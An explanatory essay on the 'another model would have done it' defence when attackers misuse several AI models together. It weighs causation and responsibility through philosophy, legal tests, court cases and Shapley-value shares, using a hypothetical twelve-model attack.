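# Could the Attacker Have Used Another Model? Replaceability and Responsibility When Several AI Models Are Misused Together

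## What is the claim that another model would have done as well?

In January and February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 network firewalls with help from at least two commercial AI services, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. This is an example of combined misuse, which is harm that an attacker causes with help from two or more AI models, usually from different providers. A provider is the company or group that releases a model or runs it as a service. Each model supplies a piece, meaning one kind of help that the attack needs, such as planning or writing code. When people ask who besides the attacker is responsible, each provider can argue that if its model had refused, the attacker would have got that piece somewhere else. This is the substitution argument. A substitute is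 a model or other source that could have supplied the piece but that the attacker did not use.

The argument is older than AI. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, begins with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. He admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but adds, correctly, that if he turns the job down someone else will take it. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa reasoned the same way. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) connected such excuses with what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) named this excuse the "excuse from alternative cause". He observed that it is more common in official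 life than in private life, because in an organisation another person often really could step into the job. Something similar may hold where several companies sell models of roughly equal ability.

### From availability to responsibility

OpenAI has publicly used a version of this argument. After a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025, a lawsuit alleged that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had helped him plan the shooting. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, a spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual responses with information that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and had not encouraged anything illegal. In a similar statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), another spokesperson drew the conclusion that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". The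 point about public sources is the substitution argument, with the internet as the substitute, while the point about encouragement is a separate defence.

Getting from "the information was available" to "we are not responsible" takes more steps than the short form suggests. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The attacker could have got this piece from a substitute.
2. If the provider had withheld the piece, the attacker would have gone to the substitute and got help that was just as good.
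3. So withholding the piece would have changed nothing about the harm.
4. A provider that would have changed nothing by withholding a piece bears little or no responsibility for the harm.
5. So this provider bears little or no responsibility.

People who use the argument tend to leave out two claims. The first is a factual claim about what the particular attacker would have done, which evidence could settle, at least in principle. The second is that making no difference means bearing no responsibility, a moral or legal claim that evidence about attackers cannot settle.

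In a weaker version of the claim, the substitute might have given slightly worse help, the same help a month later, or help that carried a higher chance of arrest. Withholding the original model's help would then have made a small difference, and the provider would be arguing that it is less responsible rather than not responsible at all.

Glover distinguished "if I don't do it, someone else will" from two similar excuses. A person who gives nothing to famine relief may say that any gift would be a drop in the ocean, which is a claim about size. A person who stays home on election day may say that one vote changes nothing, which is a claim about what other voters are doing anyway. Replaceability is separate from size, because a provider's part in an attack can be large but replaceable, or small but irreplaceable. For example, its model might have written all the code for an attack that four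 rivals could also have written. Replaceability also differs from the voting excuse, because the other voters actually vote, while a substitute has done nothing and would contribute only if the provider refused.

### Five things the argument might reduce

"Responsibility" in the conclusion is a loose word. A provider may be trying to reduce any of the following.

| What the provider wants to reduce | The question at issue |
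|---|---|
| Its causal contribution | Did the model's help bring about the harm, and how much of it? |
| Blame | Does the provider deserve criticism for supplying the piece? |
| The duty to take precautions | Must the provider test the model, watch for misuse and block dangerous requests? |
| Legal liability | Must the provider pay compensation or face a penalty? |
| The case against release | Would the world be safer if the provider kept the model back? |

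Whether a provider helped cause an attack is a separate question from whether it is to blame. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio points out that people cause many things they could not have foreseen and are not morally responsible for them. She also argues, less obviously, that someone can be responsible for something without having caused it. If she is right, a provider could still be to blame for an attack even after showing that it did not cause it. Thompson treats causation as a threshold that a person either meets or does not, and lets the degree of responsibility depend on whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Even if two providers' models were equally easy to replace, few people would blame the providers equally if one kept serving a customer despite clear signs that the customer was preparing an attack, while the other saw only innocent-looking requests.

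Release and precaution can also come apart. If rivals' models will stay on sale whatever a provider does, keeping its own model back may prevent no misuse, and that weakens the case against release. *Marginal risk is BS*, a hostile forum post, describes the reasoning in its least flattering form: other people are already building systems that might kill millions, so a developer need only worry about how much worse one more system makes things. (Risk assessors call this added amount marginal risk, the difference a model makes to the risk in some stated baseline.)

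Which safeguards a model should have after release is a further question. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, grants that the provider's position has intuitive appeal. If a similarly capable model is already available with weaker protections, a company may reasonably wonder why it should spend time and money on safeguards that do not make the world noticeably safer. But the brief adds that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model, whatever rivals do. If a safeguard protects against both deliberate misuse and accidents of this kind, the fact that attackers have alternatives removes only part of the reason to keep it.

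Williams and colleagues offer an analogy for legal liability. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. In some jurisdictions, they write, courts would still hold every one of the companies liable. The analogy is imperfect for AI models, since all five mines did expose the worker, whereas a substitute model played no part in the attack. But it does show that the law can hold a company liable even when its contribution made no difference to the outcome.

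### What can stand in for a model

OpenAI pointed to the public internet as the substitute. In a case of combined misuse, a provider might also point to a competitor's model. The choice matters because substitutes differ in what they can do and in who controls them.

A rival company's closed model may do the same work as the original, but it runs on the rival's servers, so the rival can refuse requests, close accounts or tighten its rules. An open-weight model is a more durable substitute because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and nobody can withdraw them afterwards, although running it may require computing power and technical skill. Williams and colleagues suggest that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively costly for some attackers.

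Search engines and textbooks are plausible substitutes for a model that supplied only facts. They are much weaker substitutes for one that supplied something like a working program fitted to the attacker's situation, because the attacker would still have to write the program, even if every idea in it has been published. A human helper can do such work, but the attacker has to find the helper and usually pay them, and the helper may refuse or go to the police.

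*California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, excludes information that a model outputs from its definition of catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion can therefore cover information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Developers do not agree on what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines they use.

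### "Could have", "would have", and who knew it when

"The attacker could have used another model" is a claim about which models were available, while "the attacker would have used another model" is a claim about what a particular person or group would have done. A patient, well-funded team and a bored teenager may have access to the same substitutes, but the team tries them all while the teenager gives up after one refusal. Williams and colleagues also mention that an attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may settle on a famous one that is less capable. In that case, a better substitute is available but the attacker doesn't try it.

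It can be more or less likely that another model would have done as well. In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) treat replaceability as the ease with which someone else could have taken a person's place. Ease comes in degrees, which suits AI models better than a plain yes or no.

The claim also differs depending on whether a provider makes it before release or after a harm. Thompson gives both versions of the excuse: "If I don't do it, someone else will" and "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." To make the first, a provider has to forecast what its rivals' models can do and how well their safeguards work. Williams and colleagues stress how hard this is to judge from outside, since companies keep some safeguards confidential and may exaggerate their models' performance. A provider making the second claim is explaining a harm that has already happened,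 and may have evidence that nobody had at the time of release.

A provider's forecast about whether other models could do the same thing can differ from what turns out to be true at the time of an attack. Suppose a provider releases a model in the belief that nothing else can do what it does, and investigators find after an attack that a little-known rival could have done the same. The discovery may bear on whether the model made a difference, but it is harder to see how it could make the provider's decision any better, since the provider didn't know about the rival. Now suppose that the provider checked carefully and found three good substitutes, but all three had closed the gap in their safeguards by the time of the attack. The provider's forecast was reasonable, even though its model turned out to be irreplaceable.

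### Twelve models and three pieces

In a hypothetical attack, the attacker needs a plan, working code, and messages that deceive the victims. The attacker gets each piece from a different provider's model, and for each of these models, three others could have supplied the same piece equally well.

| Piece | Model the attacker used | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | P1 | P2, P3, P4 |
| Code | C1 | C2, C3, C4 |
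| Messages | M1 | M2, M3, M4 |

That makes twelve models, three in use and nine in reserve. To keep things simple, each belongs to a different provider and can supply only its own piece. (Real models are less tidy, since one general-purpose model can often write both plans and code.) The attack succeeds only if the attacker has all three pieces, so the condition for harm is:

(P1 or P2 or P3 or P4) and (C1 or C2 or C3 or C4) and (M1 or M2 or M3 or M4)

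Models joined by "and" are complements, meaning that together they enable more harm than the sum of what each enables alone. P1, C1 and M1 each enable no harm alone (a plan, for example, is useless without code or messages), but together they enable the whole harm. Models joined by "or" are substitutes. Once the attacker has the code and the messages, either P1 or P2 is enough to complete the attack, and having both adds nothing.

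The attacker can therefore assemble a complete set of three models in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. If the provider of P1 withholds its model, 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 ways remain. If the providers of P1, C1 and M1 all withhold theirs, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways remain, so the three companies whose models were used could not have stopped the attack. Stopping it would have required all four providers of the same piece to withhold their models, and the attacker never used the models of three of those four.

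All this assumes that a substitute would have worked whenever the attacker needed one. Suppose instead that a substitute works only if the attacker knows of it, tries it, gets an answer, and finds the answer good enough. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, a single substitute works 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. With three substitutes that succeed or fail independently, at least one works about 79% of the time. On these made-up figures, withholding P1 alone would have cut the attack's chance of success from certainty to 79%, and withholding P1, C1 and M1 together would have cut it to about 50%. Assuming independence favors the providers, though. An attacker who has never heard of P2 may not have heard of P3 either, and models with similar safeguards may refuse the same request. If the three substitutes for the plan always succeed or fail together, the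 attack's chance of success without P1 falls to 41%.

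## Is a model a cause of the harm if another could have replaced it?

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, adopts it as the ordinary standard. In the twelve-model example, the test gives the odd result that no provider is a but-for cause of the harm, even though providers' models produced every piece of the attack. P1 wrote the plan that the attacker followed, but if P1's provider had withheld it, the attacker would have got an equally good plan from P2 and gone ahead, so P1 is not a but-for cause. The same reasoning applies to C1 and M1, and the nine idle models supplied nothing. The attacker is still a but-for cause.

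This problem arises because the models joined by "or" can replace one another. Combining several models does not create it by itself. Without substitutes, P1, C1 and M1 would all pass the test, because the attack needs all three pieces. As the American Law Institute explains, a person's conduct need only be one of the causes of a harm, and other causes do not affect whether it was necessary.

Whether P1 counts as a but-for cause also depends on facts that have nothing to do with P1. In an American civil case, the injured person normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. On the made-up figures used earlier, if the substitutes are independent, the attack still succeeds 79% of the time without P1, so P1 is not a but-for cause. If they succeed or fail together, the figure is 41%, so the attack would probably have failed without P1, and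 P1 is a but-for cause, even though it wrote the same plan for the same attacker in both cases.

### Why the result counts against the test

The but-for test would clear the provider, but it gives the wrong answer in much simpler cases. In *The Causal and the Moral*, Sartorio (2003) describes an assassin who shoots a victim dead while a backup waits in reserve. If the assassin had not fired, the backup would have, and the victim would have died in much the same way at about the same time. The assassin's shot fails the but-for test, yet it clearly caused the death. The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, revised his theory in response to such cases rather than conclude that the assassin did not cause the death.

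Under this test, providers also benefit from one another's carelessness. If P1 were the only model that could write the plan, it would be a cause of the attack. Once a second company releases P2 with equally poor safeguards, P1 is no longer a cause, and P2 would not be one either if the attacker had chosen it instead. Open Casebook's *Causation*, teaching materials for law students, raises this objection for two negligent people whose acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. Each could argue that the other's act would have caused the harm anyway, but the law generally does not allow a result in which neither is liable.

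The provider can still say that withholding P1 alone would have prevented nothing, but this doesn't show that P1 played no part in the attack. How much the distinction matters depends partly on what one thinks the law is for. Robertson (2009) observes that economic theories of injury law, which are concerned with the efficient use of resources, can largely do without the idea of causation. Causation is central to theories in which the law's purpose is to right wrongs between the injurer and the injured.

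### Two plans in use, or one in use and three in reserve

Replaceability can mean overdetermination or preemption, and Swenson (2019) gives an example of each in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*. In the first, Alissa and Emily both throw rocks at a window, and both rocks cause it to break. In the second, Alissa's rock breaks the window and Emily throws nothing, but Emily would have broken it if Alissa hadn't. Alissa could not have prevented the window from breaking in either case.

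An attack would be overdetermined if the attacker got a complete plan from P1 and another from P2, and used both. The earlier example of the five asbestos companies is also a case of overdetermination. The twelve-model example is a case of preemption, because the attacker uses P1's plan and never approaches P2. It would still be preemption if the attacker had collected a plan from P2 but left it unread, because P2's plan would have contributed nothing to the attack.

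A substitute is a model that the attacker did not use, so a provider that points to one is describing preemption. Overdetermination arises only when the attacker uses two models for the same piece, perhaps to check one answer against the other, and then the other model is a contributor rather than a substitute.

This counts against the provider, because its model's causal role is hardest to deny in cases of preemption. If the attacker uses both plans, it can be unclear which one the attack came from. But if the attacker uses only P1's plan, investigators can trace it from the model to the attacker to the victims, and they will find no such trail from P2. Even Swenson, who argues that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have avoided, assumes that Alissa's rock broke the window.

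A provider could give a cleverer reply, based on another of Sartorio's examples. A runaway train is heading for a person stuck on the tracks. Someone flips a switch that sends the train onto a side track, but the two tracks rejoin before they reach the person, who dies. Intuitively, flipping the switch changed the train's route but did not cause the death. The provider could say the same of using P1, arguing that the attack would have happened anyway and that using P1 rather than P2 only determined how it was carried out.

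Sartorio's explanation of the switch case suggests why this fails. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone are on a par, since each just puts the train on one of the two tracks. She proposes that if something caused an outcome, its absence would not also have caused that outcome. Now suppose P1 had refused and the attacker had gone to P2. It would be strange to call P1's refusal a cause of the attack, although a provider might insist that the refusal sent the attacker to P2. Supplying the plan and refusing to supply it are therefore not on a par. A closer match for the switch would be software that only forwards the attacker's request to P1 instead of P2.

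### Wright's repair: look only at what actually happened

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that deals with both kinds of case. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. For P1 it works like this:

1. List what was actually in place. The attacker had a plan from P1, code from C1 and messages from M1, and carried out the attack.
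2. Check that these conditions were together enough for the harm. They were.
3. Take P1's plan out of the set, and put nothing in its place. Code and messages without a plan are not enough.
4. So P1's plan was a necessary element of a sufficient set, and P1 was a cause.

The third step is the important difference from the but-for test. In the but-for test, we imagine a world without P1, where the attacker can go to P2. In Wright's test, we only remove P1's plan from a list of things that happened, which never included a plan from P2. By the same steps, C1 and M1 are also causes. If the attacker had used plans from both P1 and P2, there would be two sufficient sets, one with each plan, and both models would be causes.

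The provider might object that P2 was also available and that the attacker was determined to find a plan somewhere. Together with the code and the messages, those facts seem to guarantee the harm without any mention of P1. But for P2's availability to produce an attack, the attacker would have had to ask P2 for a plan and get one, and neither happened. The test therefore needs a fairly strict standard for when conditions are "enough". They must describe a process that ran to completion, not just show that the harm was bound to happen one way or another. Critics can fairly complain that this standard assumes some of the understanding of causation that the test was meant to supply.

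### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a more formal route, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, later compared with Wright's test. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give an early version of the definition. Put informally, a fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

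1. The fact and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some contingency, possibly an imaginary one, in which changing the fact would change the outcome.
3. In that contingency, if the fact stays as it was, the outcome still occurs, even after one puts any of the variables outside the contingency back to their actual values.
4. The fact includes nothing superfluous.

For the plan, each of the four planning models has two variables, one for whether it is available and one for whether it supplies the plan. P1 supplies the plan if P1 is available. P2, P3 and P4 each supply it only if they are available and no earlier model has done so. In the actual attack, all four models were available and P1 supplied the plan.

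P1 meets the conditions for being a cause. If P2, P3 and P4 were unavailable, there would be no plan and no attack without P1, while with P1 the attack would go ahead, as it actually did. The attack would likewise depend on P2 if P1, P3 and P4 were unavailable. But the third condition requires the attack to still happen when we restore the fact that P2 supplied no plan. With P1, P3 and P4 unavailable and no plan from P2, the attack fails, so P2 is not a cause.

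What counts as a cause under this definition depends on which variables are included. Chockler and Halpern show this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both children count as causes if the variables cover only who threw, but only Suzy does if they also cover whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if the only variables were whether each AI model was available, P1 and P2 would look identical, and all four planning models would count as causes. The definition can separate the used model from the idle ones only if someone has recorded which model the attacker used.

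### From yes or no to one quarter

All of these definitions treat causation as yes or no. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the contribution decisive. A fact that isn't a cause gets 0. In their main example, an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

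The attack depends on P1 only if P2, P3 and P4 are switched off. Those three changes give P1 a degree of responsibility of 1/4, whereas with no substitutes its degree would be 1. C1 and M1 also have degrees of 1/4, so the three degrees add up to 3/4, and with no substitutes they would add up to 3. They cannot be shares of the harm, because shares would add up to 1 in both cases. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) contrasts the degree of responsibility with measures that compare the contributors to a single outcome with one another.

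| Model, with the code and messages already in place | But-for test | NESS and Halpern-Pearl | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, used, with no substitutes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| P1, used, with three idle substitutes | Not a cause | Cause | 1/4, or 1 on another reading |
| P1, used together with P2, with no others available | Not a cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| P2, idle while the attacker uses P1 | Not a cause | Not a cause | 0 |

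The other reading follows the formal definition, in which k counts only the variables that must be changed from their actual values. In the actual attack, P2, P3 and P4 supplied no plan. If that fact is held fixed and P1 is removed, there is no plan and no attack. No other variable has to change, so k is 0 and P1's degree is 1. To get 1/4, one has to rule out this contingency as unreasonable because an available model would have supplied a plan when asked. Chockler and Halpern discuss a restriction of this kind for Billy, who never misses, and they give Suzy a degree of 1/2. But the choice between 1 and 1/4 depends on which hypothetical situations one allows, and a provider that quotes 1/4 has assumed that this one should be excluded.

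It is harder to justify lowering P1's degree of responsibility because of idle substitutes than to justify lowering a voter's in the election. The other ten voters in an 11–0 win also voted, so it seems fair to hold each voter less responsible for the result, but P2, P3 and P4 did nothing. When their presence cuts P1's degree from 1 to 1/4, the missing 3/4 does not pass to them, since each has a degree of 0. P1's degree is also the same whether a single rival helped with the attack or merely could have. And if a fifth company releases a planning model that the attacker never hears of, a careless count would lower P1's degree to 1/5.

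A degree of 1/4 means that four models would have to be unavailable before the attack failed for lack of a plan, which is useful to anyone trying to prevent another attack. Chockler and Halpern write that the degree measures, to some extent, "whether or not there are other potential causes". They also warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person acting, both of which seem necessary for moral questions. The degree is therefore hard to defend as a verdict on P1's provider.

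Their paper also defines a degree of blame for people who don't know the facts in advance. It is roughly the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew, or perhaps should have known. Suppose an attacker is going to use a provider's model, and the provider thinks it equally likely that the model has three substitutes and that it has none. On the reading that gives 1/4 for three substitutes, the expected degree is ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 1 = 5/8. A provider that never checked whether substitutes existed therefore could not claim the 1/4 just because investigators later found three.

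### Without this model, or without any model this capable?

The result of the but-for test depends on which models we imagine removing. The attack would still have happened without P1, because P2 was available. It would not have happened if no planning model this capable had been available, since that excludes all four. A provider will prefer to apply the test to P1 alone, while a victim will prefer to apply it to all four together.

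The narrow question fits a dispute about one provider better because it covers what that provider controlled. P1's provider could not have withdrawn P2. The broad question covers what all four companies did, so it suits a legislator who can set one rule for all of them. But the narrow question can be about removing either P1's answer to this attacker or P1's whole release. Removing the answer leaves P2, P3 and P4 as they were, while removing the release may not. If P1 were an open-weight model and the other three were modified copies of it, none of them would exist without that release. P1's provider would then be arguing that the attacker could have used models that its own release had made possible.

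The result of the but-for test also depends on how the harm is described. If the harm is this exact attack, carried out with this exact plan, it would not have happened without P1. But by the same reasoning, flipping the railway switch would be a cause of the death, since without the flip there would have been no death by way of the side track. Sartorio replies that this is not the kind of difference that matters causally. If P2's plan would have taken a month longer to get or would have reached fewer victims, however, P1 made a difference that a victim would notice, and it is a but-for cause of the earlier date or the extra damage.

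### A death after several drugs

Courts have had to choose among these descriptions. In April 2010 Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user in Iowa, died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence for a dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug. Banka had several other drugs in his body, and neither medical expert could say that he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause, and the jury convicted Burrage.

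The US Supreme Court reversed that conviction. Scalia (2014), in *Burrage v. United States*, wrote that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation. If a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say the victory resulted from an early home run that turned out not to matter. The government pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug, and argued that a drug should count if it contributed to a combined effect that killed. The Court rejected this argument, saying that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not.

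This is the most helpful of the three legal authorities for a provider, but it is narrower than it looks. The Court was interpreting a few words in a criminal statute, and it resolves doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favour. Burrage also remained liable to punishment for selling the heroin. The Court did not decide what happens when either of two causes would have been fatal on its own, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. It also did not deal with preemption. The other drugs were in Banka's body, whereas a substitute model plays no part in the attack. The experts were asked whether Banka would have lived had he not taken the heroin, not whether he would have bought heroin from someone else. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is whether the attack would have succeeded without the plan, and it would not have.

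Scalia also considered a rule from a leading textbook on injury law. Under it, if several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause of an event, but no one person's conduct is, then each person's conduct counts as a cause. He noted that no court had approved this wording when the textbook appeared, and the Court declined to read it into the statute. The rule would also not work well for the twelve models. P1, C1 and M1 together are not a but-for cause, because the attacker could still have used 27 other combinations. The four planning models together are a but-for cause, but if merely offering a model counts as conduct, the rule would count all four as causes, including the three the attacker never used.

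### Two sufficient causes

Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts addresses the question that *Burrage* left open, but for compensation rather than punishment. According to the text quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), when several acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the physical harm at the same time, each one "is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". So if the attacker uses equally good plans from P1 and P2, neither provider can deny causation by pointing to the other's plan. This holds even though a plan is useless without code, because the wording requires only that P1's plan would have been a but-for cause, alongside C1 and M1, if P2's plan had been absent.

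Sebok, in *Damages*, calls this the Anderson rule, after an American case about fires that merged. Causing a harm makes an actor only potentially liable, and section 27 does not settle how to divide the damages. Under a newer part of the Restatement, two wrongdoers whose acts simultaneously cause a harm are liable for all or part of it.

Read literally, section 27 covers overdetermination but not preemption, because it applies when "multiple acts occur" and P2 in the original example has done nothing towards the attack. P1's provider might therefore argue that P1 fails the but-for test and section 27 offers no exception. But then the provider would be liable if a rival had also helped the attacker, and not liable if the rival had only been able to help. That is hard to justify, because P1's part in the attack is clearer when nobody else supplied a plan.

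A related rule could matter when records are missing. Suppose that P1 and P2 were both negligently left open to misuse and one of them certainly supplied the plan, but the victim cannot reasonably prove which. Under section 28 of the American Law Institute's draft, if the victim sues all the companies whose wrongful conduct exposed the victim to the risk, those companies have to disprove causation. The victim must still prove that at least one of the companies caused the harm, so showing only that the models were available would not be enough.

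### Coal from some other mine

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, a company that wanted to dig a coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales made the substitution argument in almost its pure form. It argued that refusing permission would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, because new mines in countries such as India or Indonesia would supply the coal instead. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected this argument on both factual and logical grounds.

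On the facts, the company had not shown that the other mines would open. That depended on prices, supply and government policy, and the company had brought no evidence of how these would develop. The judge, Brian Preston, added that other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. He relied on a 2017 American decision about coal leases, in which a court had called it irrational to assume that other producers would replace every lost tonne, since losing a source of supply affects the price. Similarly, one AI provider's refusal may change what its rivals do, and an attacker's next-best option may cost more.

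The court held that if a mine's environmental impact is unacceptable, it does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative might cause the same impact. This logical objection does not depend on evidence about the market. The court was also content to say that the mine's emissions would contribute to climate change, without asking whether climate change would happen without them.

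There are three reasons to be cautious about relying on this judgment. The judge accepted elsewhere that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill because existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for this kind of coal. That seems to conflict with his doubts about substitution, although being able to supply the coal is not the same as replacing every tonne. He also found that the mine's effects on planning, views and the local community justified refusal on their own. Finally, he was deciding whether to permit a future mine, not who was liable for harm already done. The reasoning has still had some influence. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reports that a state commission refused another large coal mine in September 2019 on similar climate grounds.

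A provider with good evidence could try to distinguish its case. The court was considering mines that might never open, while P2 may already be on sale and investigators may be able to show that it writes the same plan. That would answer the objection about uncertainty, but not the court's further statement that the impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused". On that view, proof that P2 would have done the same gives a regulator a reason to look at P2 as well.

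## How much of the harm is each provider's share?

If P1, C1 and M1 all helped cause the attack, their providers can still argue about how much of the harm belongs to each of them. Suppose the attack costs its victims $10 million. An obvious way to measure P1's part is to compare that figure with the harm that would have occurred without P1. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay about measuring impact when several parties contribute to it, gives the general formula as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. For a model, it becomes:

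marginal contribution of P1 = harm with every model available − harm with only P1 removed

This is the but-for test with an amount attached. It has the same trouble with substitutes, and a different trouble with complements.

### Totals of 200% and 0%

Suppose a smaller attack does $10 million of damage and needs only a plan and code. Only P1 can write the plan, and only C1 can write the code. The attack can't happen if either model is missing, so each model's marginal contribution is the full $10 million. Together the two providers would answer for $20 million, or 200% of the harm. The EA Forum reference page *Shapley values* describes this as double counting, which occurs because contributors don't consider what would happen if the others did not cooperate.

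Now suppose the attack needs only a plan, and P1 and P2 can each write it. If either model were removed, the attacker could still get the plan from the other, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. Together, their contributions add up to 0% of the harm, even though the harm occurred.

Combined misuse contains both patterns. In the twelve-model example, every model is replaceable, so all twelve marginal contributions are zero. Without the nine idle models, P1, C1 and M1 would each have a marginal contribution of $10 million, for a total of 300% of the harm. In an intermediate case, P1 and P2 can both write the plan but only C1 can write the code, so the planning models get zero and C1 gets the whole $10 million. That total is right, but P1's provider pays nothing for a plan the attacker used, because P2 could also have written it.

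If P2 is certain to replace P1, a provider deciding whether to withhold P1 is still right to count the harm this would prevent as zero, but it is a mistake to treat that figure as P1's share of the harm.

### If the substitutes might have failed

The zeros also assume that the substitutes would certainly have worked. If P1 has n independent substitutes and each works with probability q, withholding P1 averts the attack only if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The earlier calculation used a q of 41%. With three substitutes, the probability of averting the attack is 12.5% if q is 50% and 0.1% if q is 90%.

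If the providers of P1, C1 and M1 all withhold their models, the attacker has to replace three pieces. With q at 50%, the chance of replacing any one piece is 87.5%, and the chance of replacing all three is 0.875³, or about 67%. So the three providers together prevent the attack about 33% of the time. If all twelve providers withhold their models, the attack is certain to fail.

The table gives the chance of averting the attack for different values of q. In the last column, P1's three substitutes either all work or all fail.

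| q | Withholding P1 alone | Withholding P1, C1 and M1 | Withholding P1 alone, if its substitutes work or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.2% | 88.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 33.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |

With q at 50%, P1's marginal contribution is 12.5% of $10 million, or $1.25 million on average. The figures for P1, C1 and M1 add up to $3.75 million, but withholding all three would prevent only about $3.3 million. The sum is too high because sometimes two or three of the pieces would have been irreplaceable, and the figure for each of those pieces then includes the same $10 million. The sum also leaves more than $6 million of the damage unassigned. Treating replaceability as a probability gives more realistic figures, but they still don't divide the harm into shares for each provider.

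The last column shows how much the results depend on assuming independence, which fails if providers copy one another's safeguards. Shared safeguards may leave the attacker with no working substitute. But copying can also help P1's provider, because if the attacker got a plan from P1, a P2 with the same safeguards would probably have given one too.

Which effect matters depends on what P1's provider should have done differently. If it had taken P1 off the market, P2's copied weakness would have remained, and q would be close to 1. If it had fixed the weakness and its rivals had copied the fix, the attacker couldn't have used the substitutes either, and (1 − q)ⁿ would badly understate what P1's provider could have prevented.

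A substitute may also work less well. Suppose an attack using any of the three substitutes would have caused $8 million in harm rather than $10 million. With q at 50%, withholding P1 prevents the whole $10 million 12.5% of the time and $2 million the rest of the time, an average of $3 million. Raising q or adding more substitutes of the same quality cannot bring this average below $2 million.

Delay works in a similar way. If the substitute's plan would have arrived a month later, and someone had a 10% chance of stopping the attacker during that month, the average is about $2.1 million.

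### Averaging over every order of arrival

To divide a bill, one needs shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, always provides them. Imagine the models becoming available one at a time. Each model gets the harm that becomes possible when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order. The orders are imaginary, so the dates on which companies actually released their models don't matter. For n models:

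Shapley value of P1 = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of (harm with P1 and the models before it − harm with only the models before it)

The attack becomes possible when the second model is added if both are indispensable, and when the first is added if they are perfect substitutes. Whichever model is in that position makes the attack possible, so each gets 1/2 in both cases. The shares therefore total 100%, instead of 200% for indispensable models and 0% for substitutes.

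The lopsided case, in which P1 and P2 can write the plan but only C1 can write the code, has six orders:

| Order of arrival | Model that makes the attack possible |
|---|---|
| P1, P2, C1 | C1 |
| P2, P1, C1 | C1 |
| P1, C1, P2 | C1 |
| P2, C1, P1 | C1 |
| C1, P1, P2 | P1 |
| C1, P2, P1 | P2 |

C1 makes the difference in four of the six orders, and P1 and P2 in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Being replaceable still lowers P1's share, but no longer to zero.

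The shares in the twelve-model example can be found without listing all 479,001,600 orders. Since all twelve models are in the same position, each gets 1/12, or about $833,000.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value to the marginal contribution, while admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". One practical argument for the Shapley value is that it can help providers coordinate. If each of the four planning providers calculates that its own safeguards would prevent nothing, none will pay for them, and an attack they could have stopped together will go ahead. The EA Forum page recommends Shapley values as an adjustment for problems of this kind.

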